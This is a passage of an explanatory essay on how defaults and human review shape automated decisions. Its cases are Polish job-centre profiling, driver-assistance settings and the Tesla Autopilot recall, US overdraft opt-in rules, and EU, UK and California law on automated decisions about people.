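The low override rate understates counsellors' influence, because they could also affect the profile through the answers they entered. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor chose "too much competition" if she thought the only problem was the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic result. Someone who said he would move abroad, but only for good pay, might count as willing or unwilling. Counsellors had to interpret such answers in any case, but the logging of overrides also gave them a reason to settle disagreements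 earlier, when they ticked the boxes. Like the false entries that some hospital staff were suspected of making, this would leave no sign of disagreement in the record.

Counsellors overrode fewer than 1% of profiles, although in an official evaluation 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% said it should change. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the tool used unreliable data and a misapplied statistical model, and that its designers had fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance. The low override rate is therefore no evidence that counsellors approved of the system or that the profiles were right.

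Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile. The Human Rights Commissioner challenged the scheme in the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided what personal data the tool could use. The court didn't decide whether counsellors were providing a meaningful human check. After the ruling, the government decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

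### Why judges disagreed and counsellors didn't

| | Kentucky judges | Polish counsellors |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Elected, with legal authority over bail | Job-centre staff using a ministry's system |
| Time for each case | A few minutes | About five minutes |
| To overrule the computer | Say a few words on the phone | Type a justification that stays on record |
| Riskier choice for the official | Following a lenient recommendation | Changing the profile |
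| Overruled | About two-thirds of the time, for the median judge | 0.58% of profiles |

No study has compared the judges and counsellors directly, so any explanation of the gap is an inference. Lack of time can't explain it alone, because judges also decided within minutes. Time pressure probably mattered more to counsellors because they had to write something and had other people waiting. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, finds that policy, the organisation, the profession and the technology all affected how well staff could oversee the system. It criticises earlier research for concentrating on cognitive limits such as automation bias.

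Status probably mattered too. Judges expect to make the decision themselves and can treat a recommendation as one consideration among several. The ministry had introduced profiling to standardise counsellors' work, so a counsellor who often changed the result could seem to be defying its purpose.

Judges also had an established practice to defend. Before the legislature told them to stop setting money bail for most defendants, they had been setting it in about two-thirds of cases. Counsellors had experience with unemployed people, but the three profiles were new and the ministry kept the scoring rules secret. Insisting on a familiar decision is easier than arguing that someone belongs in profile II when you don't know how the computer assigned profile III.

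The risk of blame may explain more than any of these. In both places, officials mostly chose what was safer for themselves. A judge who overruled the presumption and set money bail was unlikely to be criticised, while a judge who followed it might be blamed if the defendant later made the news. A counsellor was safer leaving the profile unchanged, since the person who lost out couldn't appeal through the job centre and might not even know which profile she had. Leaving someone in the third profile could also save work. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that not having to look after people in that profile was a big advantage.

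If this explanation is right, Kentucky's judges would have followed a recommendation to set money bail much more readily than they followed one to be lenient. HB 463 didn't test this, because it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. In Poland, the ministry could have made counsellors worry about leaving a bad profile in place, as well as about changing a good one, by checking a random sample of accepted profiles as closely as it checked altered ones.

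## Driver assistance: what drivers leave switched on

Judges and job-centre counsellors saw a score once for each case, whereas a new car has several automated systems that can act at any moment. A driver can often switch one of them off for months with one press of a button. Some systems keep the driver's last setting when the car is next started, and others go back to "on".

The systems differ in how much they do. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes only when a collision is imminent. Lane departure warning alerts a driver who drifts out of her lane without signalling, and lane departure prevention also nudges the car back. Speed warning systems, a form of "intelligent speed assistance", get the speed limit from road signs or a map and alert a driver who exceeds it. Partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Volvo's Pilot Assist, steers, accelerates and brakes continuously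 while the driver supervises.

| System | Usual state when the car starts | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | On, whatever the driver chose last time | It brakes in an emergency |
| Lane departure warning and prevention | As the driver left it | The last setting applies |
| Speed warnings in the US | As the driver left them | The last setting applies |
| Speed assistance in the EU | On | It warns |
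| Partial automation | Off | She drives the car herself |

With partial automation, the driver steers by default until she switches the system on. After that, the car keeps steering unless she intervenes. She then has the same job as an investor whose program trades automatically, except that she has seconds to object and the investor has a week.

### What observers found in parked cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, has repeatedly sent observers to dealerships to check the settings of cars in for service. In the first survey, all but one of 184 Hondas had forward collision warning on, while only a third had lane departure warning on, according to ITS International's *Most Honda owners turn lane departure warning says IIHS*. A 2016 survey covered nine makers. In the latest survey, observers checked 2,384 vehicles from six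 makers near Washington, DC, between August and October 2023 (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024, *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*).

| Feature switched on | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Front crash prevention | 93% | 96% |
| Lane departure warning or prevention | 51% | 87% |
| Visual speed warning | – | 70% |
| Audible speed warning | – | 14% |

The 2023 figure in the first row covers only the 293 vehicles in which emergency braking would have stayed off once switched off, because most carmakers have removed the option of switching it off or made the system come back on at every start. Automatic braking was on in 93% of these vehicles, and the rest of the 96% had only the warning. The system was off in 14% of Ford F-150 pickup trucks. Ford allows this partly because owners may fit equipment such as a snow plough to the front bumper.

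The rise in the use of lane departure systems partly reflects which cars the observers saw. Mazdas and Volvos each made up about a third of the 2023 sample, and both had high rates, with the system on in nearly all the Mazdas. Without the Mazdas, the published figures imply a rate of about 82%, still far above 51%. Use of lane departure prevention also rose at Ford, Honda and Volvo, the other makers in both surveys. In the earlier survey, no maker's overall rate exceeded 77%, according to slides by Wakeman (2025).

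### Annoyance, effort and the factory setting

Drivers mostly switch off features that bother them in ordinary driving. Many people change lanes without signalling, which sets off the lane warning even though they meant to change lanes. Collision warnings sound much less often. There is a similar difference between routine and rare warnings on a hospital's prescription screen.

Carmakers have made lane systems less irritating since 2016. Many now vibrate the steering wheel instead of beeping. Hyundai and Kia, the only two makers in the 2023 survey that still relied mainly on sound, had the highest share of systems switched off. Most systems now also steer. In the earlier survey, systems that could steer were 35% more likely to be on than those that only warned. Later tests found that the systems drivers kept on tended to steer sooner and prevent more drifts. The 2023 survey also suggests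 that drivers are more likely to leave steering systems on, but it included only 22 cars with a warning-only system.

The effort needed to switch a system off matters as well. After adjusting for the maker, the car's age and other differences, Cox and colleagues found that lane systems were 15% more likely to be on when drivers had to open a settings menu to switch them off than when they could press a button. The effect is modest, and data from Mazdas suggest that it depends on how much drivers want to switch the system off. The lane system was on in about 99% of Mazdas with a button that switched it off until the driver turned it back on, and in nearly 100% of those where drivers had to use the menu.

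The Mazdas with the menu also had a button that switched off several assistance systems for one trip. A driver who dislikes one warning can press this button and lose several kinds of help at once. The observers recorded only the lasting setting, so they counted a driver who pressed the button every morning as having the lane system on.

Factory settings seem to explain a good deal about which speed warnings drivers leave on. A 2017 Mazda manual gives the default as displaying the speed limit without a warning. Among the Mazdas, 77% showed only the limit, 22% had the visual warning on and 2% had the audible one, so most owners kept the default if the other Mazdas left the factory with the same setting. The visual warning was on in a much higher share of Hondas, and three of the five Honda versions with that warning came with it switched on. The makers' cars differ in other ways too, and Cox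 and colleagues didn't know every factory setting, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

In a separate IIHS survey, over 60% of drivers said they would be willing to keep an audible speed warning on, yet it was on in only 14% of the cars that had one. People may have overstated their patience, but their answers also depended on the threshold. While 80% said they would accept a warning at 10 mph over the limit, only 30% said so for 1–2 mph over, and Mazda and Honda set the threshold at the limit itself, according to their manuals. To get a warning that most people said they would accept, a Mazda owner had to switch on the sound and raise the threshold.

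### Europe's restart rule

European Union rules determine whether speed assistance is on when a new car starts, regardless of the manufacturer's preference or the driver's last choice. New cars registered since July 2024 must have the system, according to *Assessment of ADAS and DCAS* (2026) by the FIA European Bureau, an office of the international federation of motoring clubs. The system may start with a visual alert, but must follow it with a sound or vibration if the driver doesn't slow down. Cox and colleagues write that a driver can switch the system off for a trip, but it must come back on the next time the car starts.

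If a car resets its speed warnings to on at every start, a driver who dislikes them has to switch them off on every trip instead of just once. At three trips a day, that is about 1,100 times a year. Suppose 60 out of 100 drivers dislike the warnings. If the car remembers their choice, the warnings are on for 40% of trips. If the warnings reset and those 60 drivers switch them off on three trips out of four, the warnings are on for 55% of trips. The increase comes entirely from trips on which drivers forget or don't bother to switch the warnings off, and it would shrink if doing so became a habit.

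To test that, researchers would have to count trips, but the available surveys cover habits instead. In a British survey, Brake's *Choosing a new vehicle*, 10.9% said they had switched off speed assistance, which could mean once or every day. Britain is also outside the EU, although carmakers sell many of the same models there. In a German survey of more than 500 truck drivers, reported by Trans.info, the share who did not regularly use a feature was 56% for lane keeping, 16% for speed assistance and 5% for emergency braking. American car drivers also switch off lane systems more often than emergency braking, but in the 2023 survey they used speed warnings least.

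Among more than 13,500 European motoring-club members, nearly a third said they did not use lane keeping and another third said they turned it off, according to FIA. These answers suggest much lower use than the 87% in American dealerships, but observers inspected the American cars while the Europeans reported their own behavior, and the systems may not be the same. Mistakes are a likely reason drivers switch off speed assistance. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety body, complains in Autonomous Vehicle International that some systems misread limits or intervene unexpectedly. If a system turns back on at the start of every trip, drivers who switched it off because of these mistakes may encounter them again.

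### The Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot raises a different problem, which is that drivers who choose to switch it on may then stop watching the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating in August 2021 after Teslas hit stopped emergency vehicles, and it reviewed 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sets aside about half of them, mostly because data were missing or because Autopilot or the Tesla was not at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the car struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In another 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.

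In the remaining 111, the driver first switched off the automatic steering by accident. Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with a cruise control that adjusts the car's speed to the traffic. Turning the wheel far enough switched off Autosteer but not the cruise control, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it without doing enough to keep them attentive, and linked apparent misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes. On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly all of its cars on US roads. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. The remedy was a software update with five parts, listed in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

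| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't realise that Autosteer has stopped | Optional "single-pull" activation, with which turning the wheel also stops the cruise control and the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | More monitoring just after activation |
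| Drivers repeatedly ignore warnings | One-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns |
| Warnings are hard to see | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

On recalled cars, single-pull activation was off by default. Owners had to turn it on in a menu and could turn it off again, even while driving. Owners who did nothing got the other changes that applied to their cars, but not the one meant to make clear that the car had stopped steering. People who don't know they are confused about a control have little reason to look for a setting that would make it clearer.

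On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the first investigation, NHTSA opened a "recall query" to find out whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives two reasons: the setting was optional and reversible, and 20 cars had crashed with the update installed. NHTSA also ran tests with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in how the attention warnings started before and after the update.

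| Type of crash | Before the recall | With the update installed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Front of car struck something | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Steering cancelled by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The mix of crashes is almost the same in both columns, so there's no sign that the update prevented one type more effectively than another. It could still have reduced all three types by the same proportion, which would leave the mix unchanged. The totals don't show whether it did, because they cover different lengths of time and don't account for how far people drove. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with Autopilot on and off, before and after the update, and for weekly counts of cars with single-pull activation on. Those figures would show how many owners left the default and whether crashes became rarer.

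By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, almost 99%, had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure counts installations, so a car counts as repaired even if single-pull activation is switched off. Digital Trends' timeline, which runs to October 2026, lists the opening of the recall query but no result.

By then the regulator had largely turned its attention to Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also requires supervision. In March 2026 NHTSA stepped up an investigation, covering 3.2 million cars, into whether the system detects poor visibility and warns the driver. In September, a member of Congress asked what the government was doing about 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The following month a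 Tesla drove into a closed section of a California freeway and seriously injured two police officers. Its driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, though investigators had not confirmed that the system was in use.

In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described federal filings reporting that one of the two systems was engaged in three more deadly crashes. Redactions in the filings limit what outsiders can learn about the causes. These cases don't show whether the 2023 recall worked, and those involving Full Self-Driving concern a different product from Autopilot.

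### What drivers learn from attention reminders

Attention reminders are meant to counter automation complacency by making drivers show that they are still present. An IIHS study followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. According to Fast Company Middle East, they covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and set off 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel.

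Quartz reports that first reminders became 26% more frequent between the first week and the fourth, while the rate at which they escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64%. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again sooner after a warning stopped. They had become better at answering reminders but apparently not at avoiding them. Only 16 warnings (0.4%) led to the driver being locked out of Autopilot.

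About half of the alerts came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. The system also couldn't detect where the driver was looking. Drivers who get these alerts learn to move the wheel, which they can do while reading a text message. All 14 drivers got alerts, however, so the study can't show whether they would have behaved worse without them.

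Volvo's Pilot Assist raised similar concerns. In an early field trial, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with the system as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. A later analysis compared three groups with different versions of the software. Throughout the month, one group was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system. The researchers couldn't say whether the software explained the differences between groups, but Pilot Assist was associated with more distraction in all three (IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*).

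Newer monitors watch the driver's face, which is a more direct sign of attention. Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera since 2024, but according to its owner's manual, camera monitoring won't activate if something covers the lens, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Tesla also has a reason to issue fewer reminders, since drivers dislike them. Elon Musk, its chief executive, has said that a recent version of Full Self-Driving "nags" drivers less, according to SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the dropped reminders were false alarms.

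### From settings to crashes

Emergency braking has the clearest link between a setting and an outcome. Studies consistently find that it reduces front-to-rear crashes, by up to half, and it works even if the driver is looking at her phone. Lane departure warning has a smaller effect. IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* reports that it cut relevant crashes by 11% and those with injuries by 21%, and suggests the benefit would have been larger if drivers had kept the warning on.

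A rough calculation shows how much larger. The average reduction across all equipped cars is

E = u × e

where u is the share of cars with the feature on and e is the reduction in those cars. If u was 51%, as in the 2016 survey, an average reduction of 11% means that e was about 22%. Raising u to 87% would then increase the average reduction to about 19%. IIHS's president predicted an improvement of this kind when the 2023 survey came out, but the survey itself measured only settings.

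The calculation assumes that the extra users benefit as much as the earlier ones, which is doubtful. Cars with the lane system on were nearly twice as likely to have speed warnings on too, so some drivers seem to welcome help in general, and they may already have been more careful. A warning also works only if the driver responds to it. IIHS researchers found that 34% of the drivers in 631 lane-drift crashes were physically incapacitated. Automatic steering could help some of those drivers, and studies suggest slightly larger reductions for lane departure prevention.

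Partial automation uses much of the same technology, but there is little evidence that it prevents crashes. According to IIHS, studies of BMW and Nissan vehicles found no safety benefit beyond that of features such as emergency braking. Emergency braking acts after the driver has failed to react, whereas partial automation steers while the driver is still supposed to be watching. Crashes that happen because the driver has looked away must therefore be subtracted from any it prevents.

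## Legal defaults: overdraft cover and automated decisions about people

Since 2010, US banks have needed a customer's advance agreement to charge overdraft fees on cash-machine withdrawals and one-off card payments. An overdraft occurs when a bank pays out more than the account holds. Customers have to reject this default only once, unlike the speed warnings in new cars, which European law requires to come back on at every start. Regulators have collected records from millions of accounts, which show who left the default and roughly what it cost them.

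### A yes or no at the checkout

When a customer with $5 in her account tries to buy $20 of groceries with a debit card, the bank's software has to authorise or decline the payment while she stands at the till. Before 2010, many banks had programmed it to authorise such payments up to a set limit and charge a fee. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013), a law-review article on why some defaults don't hold, puts the average fee at $27 and the median card overdraft at $20. At those figures, a customer who repays the bank a week later has in effect borrowed at an annual interest rate of over 7,000%.

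The opt-in requirement comes from *Electronic Fund Transfers*, a rule the US Federal Reserve issued in 2009. It took effect on 1 July 2010 for new accounts and on 15 August for existing ones. If the customer has never responded to the bank's offer of overdraft cover, the software now typically declines her grocery payment and she pays no fee. If she has opted in, it may pay the shop and charge her a fee.

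Software decides in both cases, and the default determines whether it may lend to her for a fee. Paid lending stays off until she switches it on, which makes this a manual default. But one consent covers every later payment until she withdraws it, much like an "allow" rule for an AI assistant. According to *Study of Overdraft Programs* (2013) by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now administers the rule, some banks also ask each time at their own cash machines. The screen warns of a possible fee, and the customer can cancel the withdrawal.

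The rule doesn't cover cheques or regular bills. Consumers had told the Federal Reserve that they wanted banks to pay these, because the money often goes towards rent or a mortgage and a shop or landlord may charge for a bounced payment. A customer who keeps the default can therefore still run up overdraft fees.

Several safeguards support the default. The eCFR's *Requirements for overdraft services*, the official online text of the regulation, requires banks to describe card cover in a separate notice, get the customer's active consent, and confirm that consent in writing with a reminder that the customer can withdraw it. Banks must give customers who don't opt in the same account terms as those who do, apart from the cover itself.

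### Who left the default

The CFPB's 2013 study covered a group of large banks. The first two figures in the table are from the end of 2011 and the rest are from the end of 2010. The overdraft counts include payments that the banks returned unpaid.

| Accounts | Opted in |
|---|---:|
| All accounts | 16.1% |
| Accounts opened during 2011 | 22.3% |
| No overdrafts in the first half of 2010 | 11.3% |
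| 1–3 overdrafts | 27.1% |
| 4–10 overdrafts | 34.6% |
| More than 10 overdrafts | 44.7% |

The overall rate overstates the default's strength because it includes inactive accounts and some that the banks didn't allow to opt in. The last row, which covers people who had overdrawn more than ten times in six months, is more informative. Regulators most wanted to protect these people, and nearly half of them had left the default within a few months.

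Low, Nagypál and colleagues (2017) later found a lower opt-in rate in a broader group. Their CFPB report, *Data Point*, examined about 240,000 accounts in regular use in 2011 and 2012. Among frequent overdrafters, defined as those with more than ten overdrafts or returned payments in a year, 30.5% had opted in, compared with 12.2% of other accounts. Frequent overdrafters held 9% of the accounts but paid 79% of the overdraft and returned-payment fees.

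### How banks undid it

Willis argues that a legal default is likely to fail when a firm profits if customers switch away from it, the firm can reach them as they choose, the decision is confusing, and customers are unsure what they want. Standard theories of defaults predict that confusion and uncertainty will keep people with the default, but Willis argues that a determined firm can use both to its advantage.

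The banks had a motive. They often charge about $35 for an overdraft. The CFPB's *Overdraft and NSF Practices at Very Large Financial Institutions* (2024) estimates that an overdraft costs a large bank $3 to $14 on average, including losses on money that customers never repay.

Banks also controlled the forms, screens and conversations through which people chose. Existing customers could opt in by pressing a button at a cash machine or posting a stamped card. The regulation explicitly allowed banks to require people opening an account to tick either "yes" or "no", so keeping the default took exactly as much effort as leaving it. Some banks also turned the legal default into a compulsory choice for existing customers, by blocking their online banking until they answered on a page the bank had designed.

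Refusing overdraft cover could take more effort than agreeing to it, because banks kept calling frequent overdrafters at home and approaching them in branches. In one survey that Willis cites, almost half of those who had opted in said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. A programmer who keeps manual approval in Claude Code also sees repeated offers to switch, but switching would spare her approval prompts she finds tedious, while customers who opted in to stop the marketing were escaping an annoyance the bank had created.

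Banks also presented the default as a loss, with slogans such as "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection". They could do this because they were allowed to collect consent before the rule took effect, while customers still had the cover. Many customers misunderstood what they were opting in to. Nearly two-thirds of those who had opted in said they wanted to avoid bounced cheques, which the rule didn't affect, and 60% said they wanted to avoid a fee for declined card payments, although no such fee existed.

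In a 2012 survey, more than half of those who had paid a fee on a card or cash-machine overdraft in the past year believed they had never opted in to overdraft cover. Some had probably forgotten, but poor records may also have played a part. Examiners found that some banks couldn't show that customers had consented before being charged these fees, according to the CFPB's *Improper Overdraft Opt-In Practices* (2024). Pew's *Overdraft Does Not Meet the Needs of Most Consumers* (2017) reports that nearly 70% of people who had paid a debit-card overdraft fee in the past year didn't know they could have such payments declined at no cost.

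The differences between banks are the best evidence for Willis's argument. By the end of 2010, an average of 65.6% of the heaviest overdrafters had opted in at the two banks with the highest rates, compared with 16.2% at the two with the lowest. All four banks operated under the same legal default. Their customers surely differed, but a fourfold gap among such frequent overdrafters suggests that the way banks presented the choice had a large effect.

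### Why the default didn't simply fail

Willis concludes that the rule "dramatically failed" to help frequent overdrafters, which seems too strong given the later figures. Almost 70% of frequent overdrafters in the 2017 report still had the default, although banks had strong reasons to move them out of it. Before the rule, a bank that offered automatic cover could charge all its frequent overdrafters for card overdrafts without asking them first.

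Some of the evidence for very high opt-in rates is also selective. Willis cites a rate of about 60% at community banks, but it comes from a trade association's survey and covers only members that offered the choice. Another association reported 16% across 18 of its members. In the community-bank survey, 41% of banks said they wouldn't authorise a card payment unless the account held enough money, so their customers had no cover to opt into.

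Not everyone who opted in was making a mistake. In the 2012 survey, more than three-quarters of people who had overdrawn said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay $35. The share was lower, but still over half, among those who had overdrawn more than ten times. If a sizeable minority of frequent overdrafters wanted the cover, an opt-in rate of 30% isn't obviously too high. The more serious problem is that the wrong people may have opted in, since many who paid the fees would have preferred to have the payment declined.

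This could happen even without pressure from banks if, as Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue, people leave defaults they don't understand. Their explanation is compatible with Willis's but suggests a different remedy. A ban on repeated marketing would address the banks' pressure but do little for a customer who has misjudged how often she will overdraw.

### What keeping it was worth

Low and colleagues compared frequent overdrafters who had opted in with those who hadn't. The figures below are medians, and they cover one year unless stated otherwise.

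| | Kept the default | Opted in |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overdrafts | 18 | 22 |
| Overdraft fees | 5 | 19, less 1 refund |
| Card overdrafts with a fee | 0 | 12 |
| Card overdrafts without a fee | 12 | 1 |
| Card purchases per month | 28.0 | 26.2 |
| Credit score | 573 | 571 |

Customers who opted in had four more overdrafts a year but paid 13 more fees. At the typical fee of $34, the extra fees come to $442 a year, or about $110 for each extra overdraft. These customers didn't make more card purchases, which suggests the cover rarely let through a payment the bank would otherwise have declined.

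People who kept the default still overdrew by card 12 times a year, which can happen because a card payment doesn't leave the account straight away. Low and colleagues give the example of a customer with $100 who spends $45 by card. The bank authorises the payment because the money is there. The next day, before the card payment has settled, an $80 cheque arrives and leaves her $25 overdrawn. The bank will probably charge her for the cheque whichever setting she has. When the card payment settles, the bank can charge her a second fee only if she has opted in.

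A customer who opts in for emergencies therefore also agrees to fees on purchases she could afford when she made them. She can check her balance before every payment and still be charged a fee. The official notice explains the fee, but few people would work this out from it.

The comparison can't show exactly how much the default saved. People who expected to overdraw may have been more likely to opt in, and those who opted in had somewhat higher monthly deposits, though their credit scores and balances were almost the same as other customers'. Banks' records also omit declined payments, so they can't show how often people had to leave their shopping at the till. Willis notes that most people who overdraw have a cheaper source of money that day, such as a savings account or credit card. That may be less true of those who overdraw most, since fewer than half of people with more than 20 overdrafts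 or returned payments a year had a general credit card.

Changes over time support the same conclusion. The CFPB's 2013 study compared fees in the first and second halves of 2010 for people who had overdrawn more than ten times in the first half. Fees fell by $453 per account among those who kept the default and by $107 among those who opted in. Part of each fall was probably a return to normal after an unusually bad six months. Comparing the two groups removes some of that effect, but the difference (published as $347 because of rounding) would still overstate the benefit if people who expected to overdraw more were more likely to opt in. Even half that saving would be large for someone with a typical balance of about $300.

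### The rule in 2026

The opt-in requirement was still in the official text of the regulation in July 2026. In December 2024 the CFPB issued a separate rule to limit overdraft charges. It would have required banks and credit unions with at least $10 billion in assets to charge no more than $5, charge a higher amount that covered their costs, or treat overdrafts as loans with fuller disclosure. Congress overturned the rule before its October 2025 start date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress Repeals CFPB's Overdraft Rule* (2025). The CFPB can't reissue it in substantially the same form without new legislation.

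Willis had argued that defaults of this kind need limits on what firms may do once customers leave the default. The price cap would have been such a limit, because a bank that can charge only $5 gains much less from persuading someone to opt in. Meanwhile, banks' revenue from overdrafts and returned payments fell by nearly half between 2020 and 2023, with the opt-in rule unchanged, as some banks voluntarily lowered their fees or stopped charging them. Banks can easily reverse such cuts. BMO lowered its fee from $36 to $15 in 2022 and raised it to $20 in 2026, according to Money Talks News' *Overdraft Fees Hit an Estimated $12.4 Billion in 2025*.

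### One loan application under three laws

Unlike the overdraft rule, which governs what the software decides, laws on automated decisions about people govern whether software may decide alone and what someone must do to get a human decision. For example, a self-employed electrician applies online for a loan to buy a van. The lender's software refuses her in seconds because it treats her irregular income as a sign of risk, although she would have repaid the loan.

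In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation gives the refusal of an online credit application as an example. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice read this right as a ban that applies whether or not the person invokes it, so a lender that wants to make such decisions must find an exception.

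SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could avoid the ban by arguing that it only calculated the score and the lender made the decision, while the lender could avoid it because a member of staff passed on the result.

Three exceptions make a solely automated decision lawful: it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or she gives explicit consent. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, she can ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result. The default has then changed from manual to automatic, because she has to act to get a human involved.

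Consent brings back the problem that Willis identified, because the lender designs the application form. Someone who needs a van is likely to tick whatever box leads to the loan. But the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, so a ticked box may not count as valid consent if the lender offers no other route. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use by stating that an automated decision can be necessary even if a human could have made it.

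The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 but replaced it in February 2026, when the relevant provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. The lender may now generally let software decide from the start, but it must tell the electrician about the decision and enable her to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. If she does nothing, the refusal stands. The stricter approach still applies to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. These normally need her explicit consent or a specific basis in law.

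California's privacy regulator requires businesses covered by its rules to give people notice before using automated technology for a significant decision, explaining what the technology does and how to opt out. The electrician could opt out and have a person consider her application. However, the lender doesn't have to offer this if it lets her appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision, which leaves her in much the same position as in Britain. Businesses also don't have to offer an opt-out for some uses in hiring, admissions and the allocation of work. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions.

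| | European Union | United Kingdom | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| May software decide alone? | Only under an exception | Generally yes, with safeguards | Yes, after notice |
| Who must act first? | The lender, to establish an exception | The applicant, to seek review | The applicant, to opt out or appeal |
| If she does nothing | A person decides, unless an exception applies | The automated refusal stands | The automated refusal stands |
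| Main limits | Contract, law or explicit consent | Stricter rules for sensitive data | Lender may offer an appeal instead of an opt-out |
| Applies from | May 2018 | February 2026 | January 2027 for existing uses |

California's rules name lending as a significant decision, but much lending falls outside them, and the purpose of the loan matters. The state's privacy law exempts personal data covered by federal financial-privacy law, which includes most data from people borrowing for their households. It also exempts much of the use of credit reports. If the electrician wanted the same van for family holidays, she would probably lose most of these rights.

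### When the applicant has to ask

Human review on request can correct only the refusals that people challenge. Suppose software wrongly refuses 100 applicants in a batch of 1,000 refusals. The number who eventually get the right answer is

100 × a × c

where a is the share of wrongly refused applicants whose cases reach a person and c is the reviewer's catch rate. If a person reviews every refusal and catches half the mistakes, 50 applicants benefit. If only one wrongly refused applicant in ten asks for a review, the same reviewer helps five. Even a perfect reviewer would help just ten.

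But people who review every decision may catch a smaller share of the mistakes. The testers who approved a coding agent's commands caught only about 5% of dangerous ones after 50 or more prompts. A loan officer as worn down as they were would correct five of the 100 mistakes, as many as a careful colleague who sees only the challenged cases. Applicants who complain may also supply information the software never had, such as why a builder's income drops every winter. Review on request is therefore a reasonable design if people know about it and find it easy to use.

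In the overdraft figures, the people with most at stake were the most likely to leave the default, which gives some reason to hope that the people who most need human review would ask for it. But few people who paid a fee knew they could have avoided it, which is reason to doubt that a notice is enough. Lenders have less motive to obstruct the choice than banks had. Human review takes staff time, but wrongly refusing a borrower also loses a customer. A lender could still discourage requests by warning, accurately, that a human decision will take two weeks.

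### What counts as a human decision

All three systems depend on what counts as human involvement, because a lender can avoid the rules on automated decisions by putting a person in the process. European data protection authorities have said since 2018 that this person's involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The test in British law is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", and the lender must consider how far profiling produced the result.

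California's definition is the most concrete. The person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The Polish job-centre counsellors had the formal power to change a profile but hardly ever did. That power alone wouldn't have met the definition, and they would have had trouble interpreting the output because they didn't know the scoring rules.

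These definitions describe the reviewer's position more than how well she reviews. A loan officer could meet every condition on paper and still agree with the software each time, because she trusts it or has 200 more files to read. Her override rate alone wouldn't show whether she was checking properly. A lender could find out by adding a few applications with known errors to her cases, as researchers did with pilots and programmers, and counting how many she catches.

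The EU's AI Act addresses this problem more directly. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that score people's creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. She must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias".

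Awareness of this bias is a weak remedy if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that training and instructions don't prevent it. The power to reverse a decision is more useful, but Article 14 doesn't require a person to decide first or to examine every case. It generally requires two competent people to verify a result separately before anyone acts on it only when the system does remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. The electrician's lender could satisfy Article 14 with one trained employee who sees the software's refusal before opening the file.

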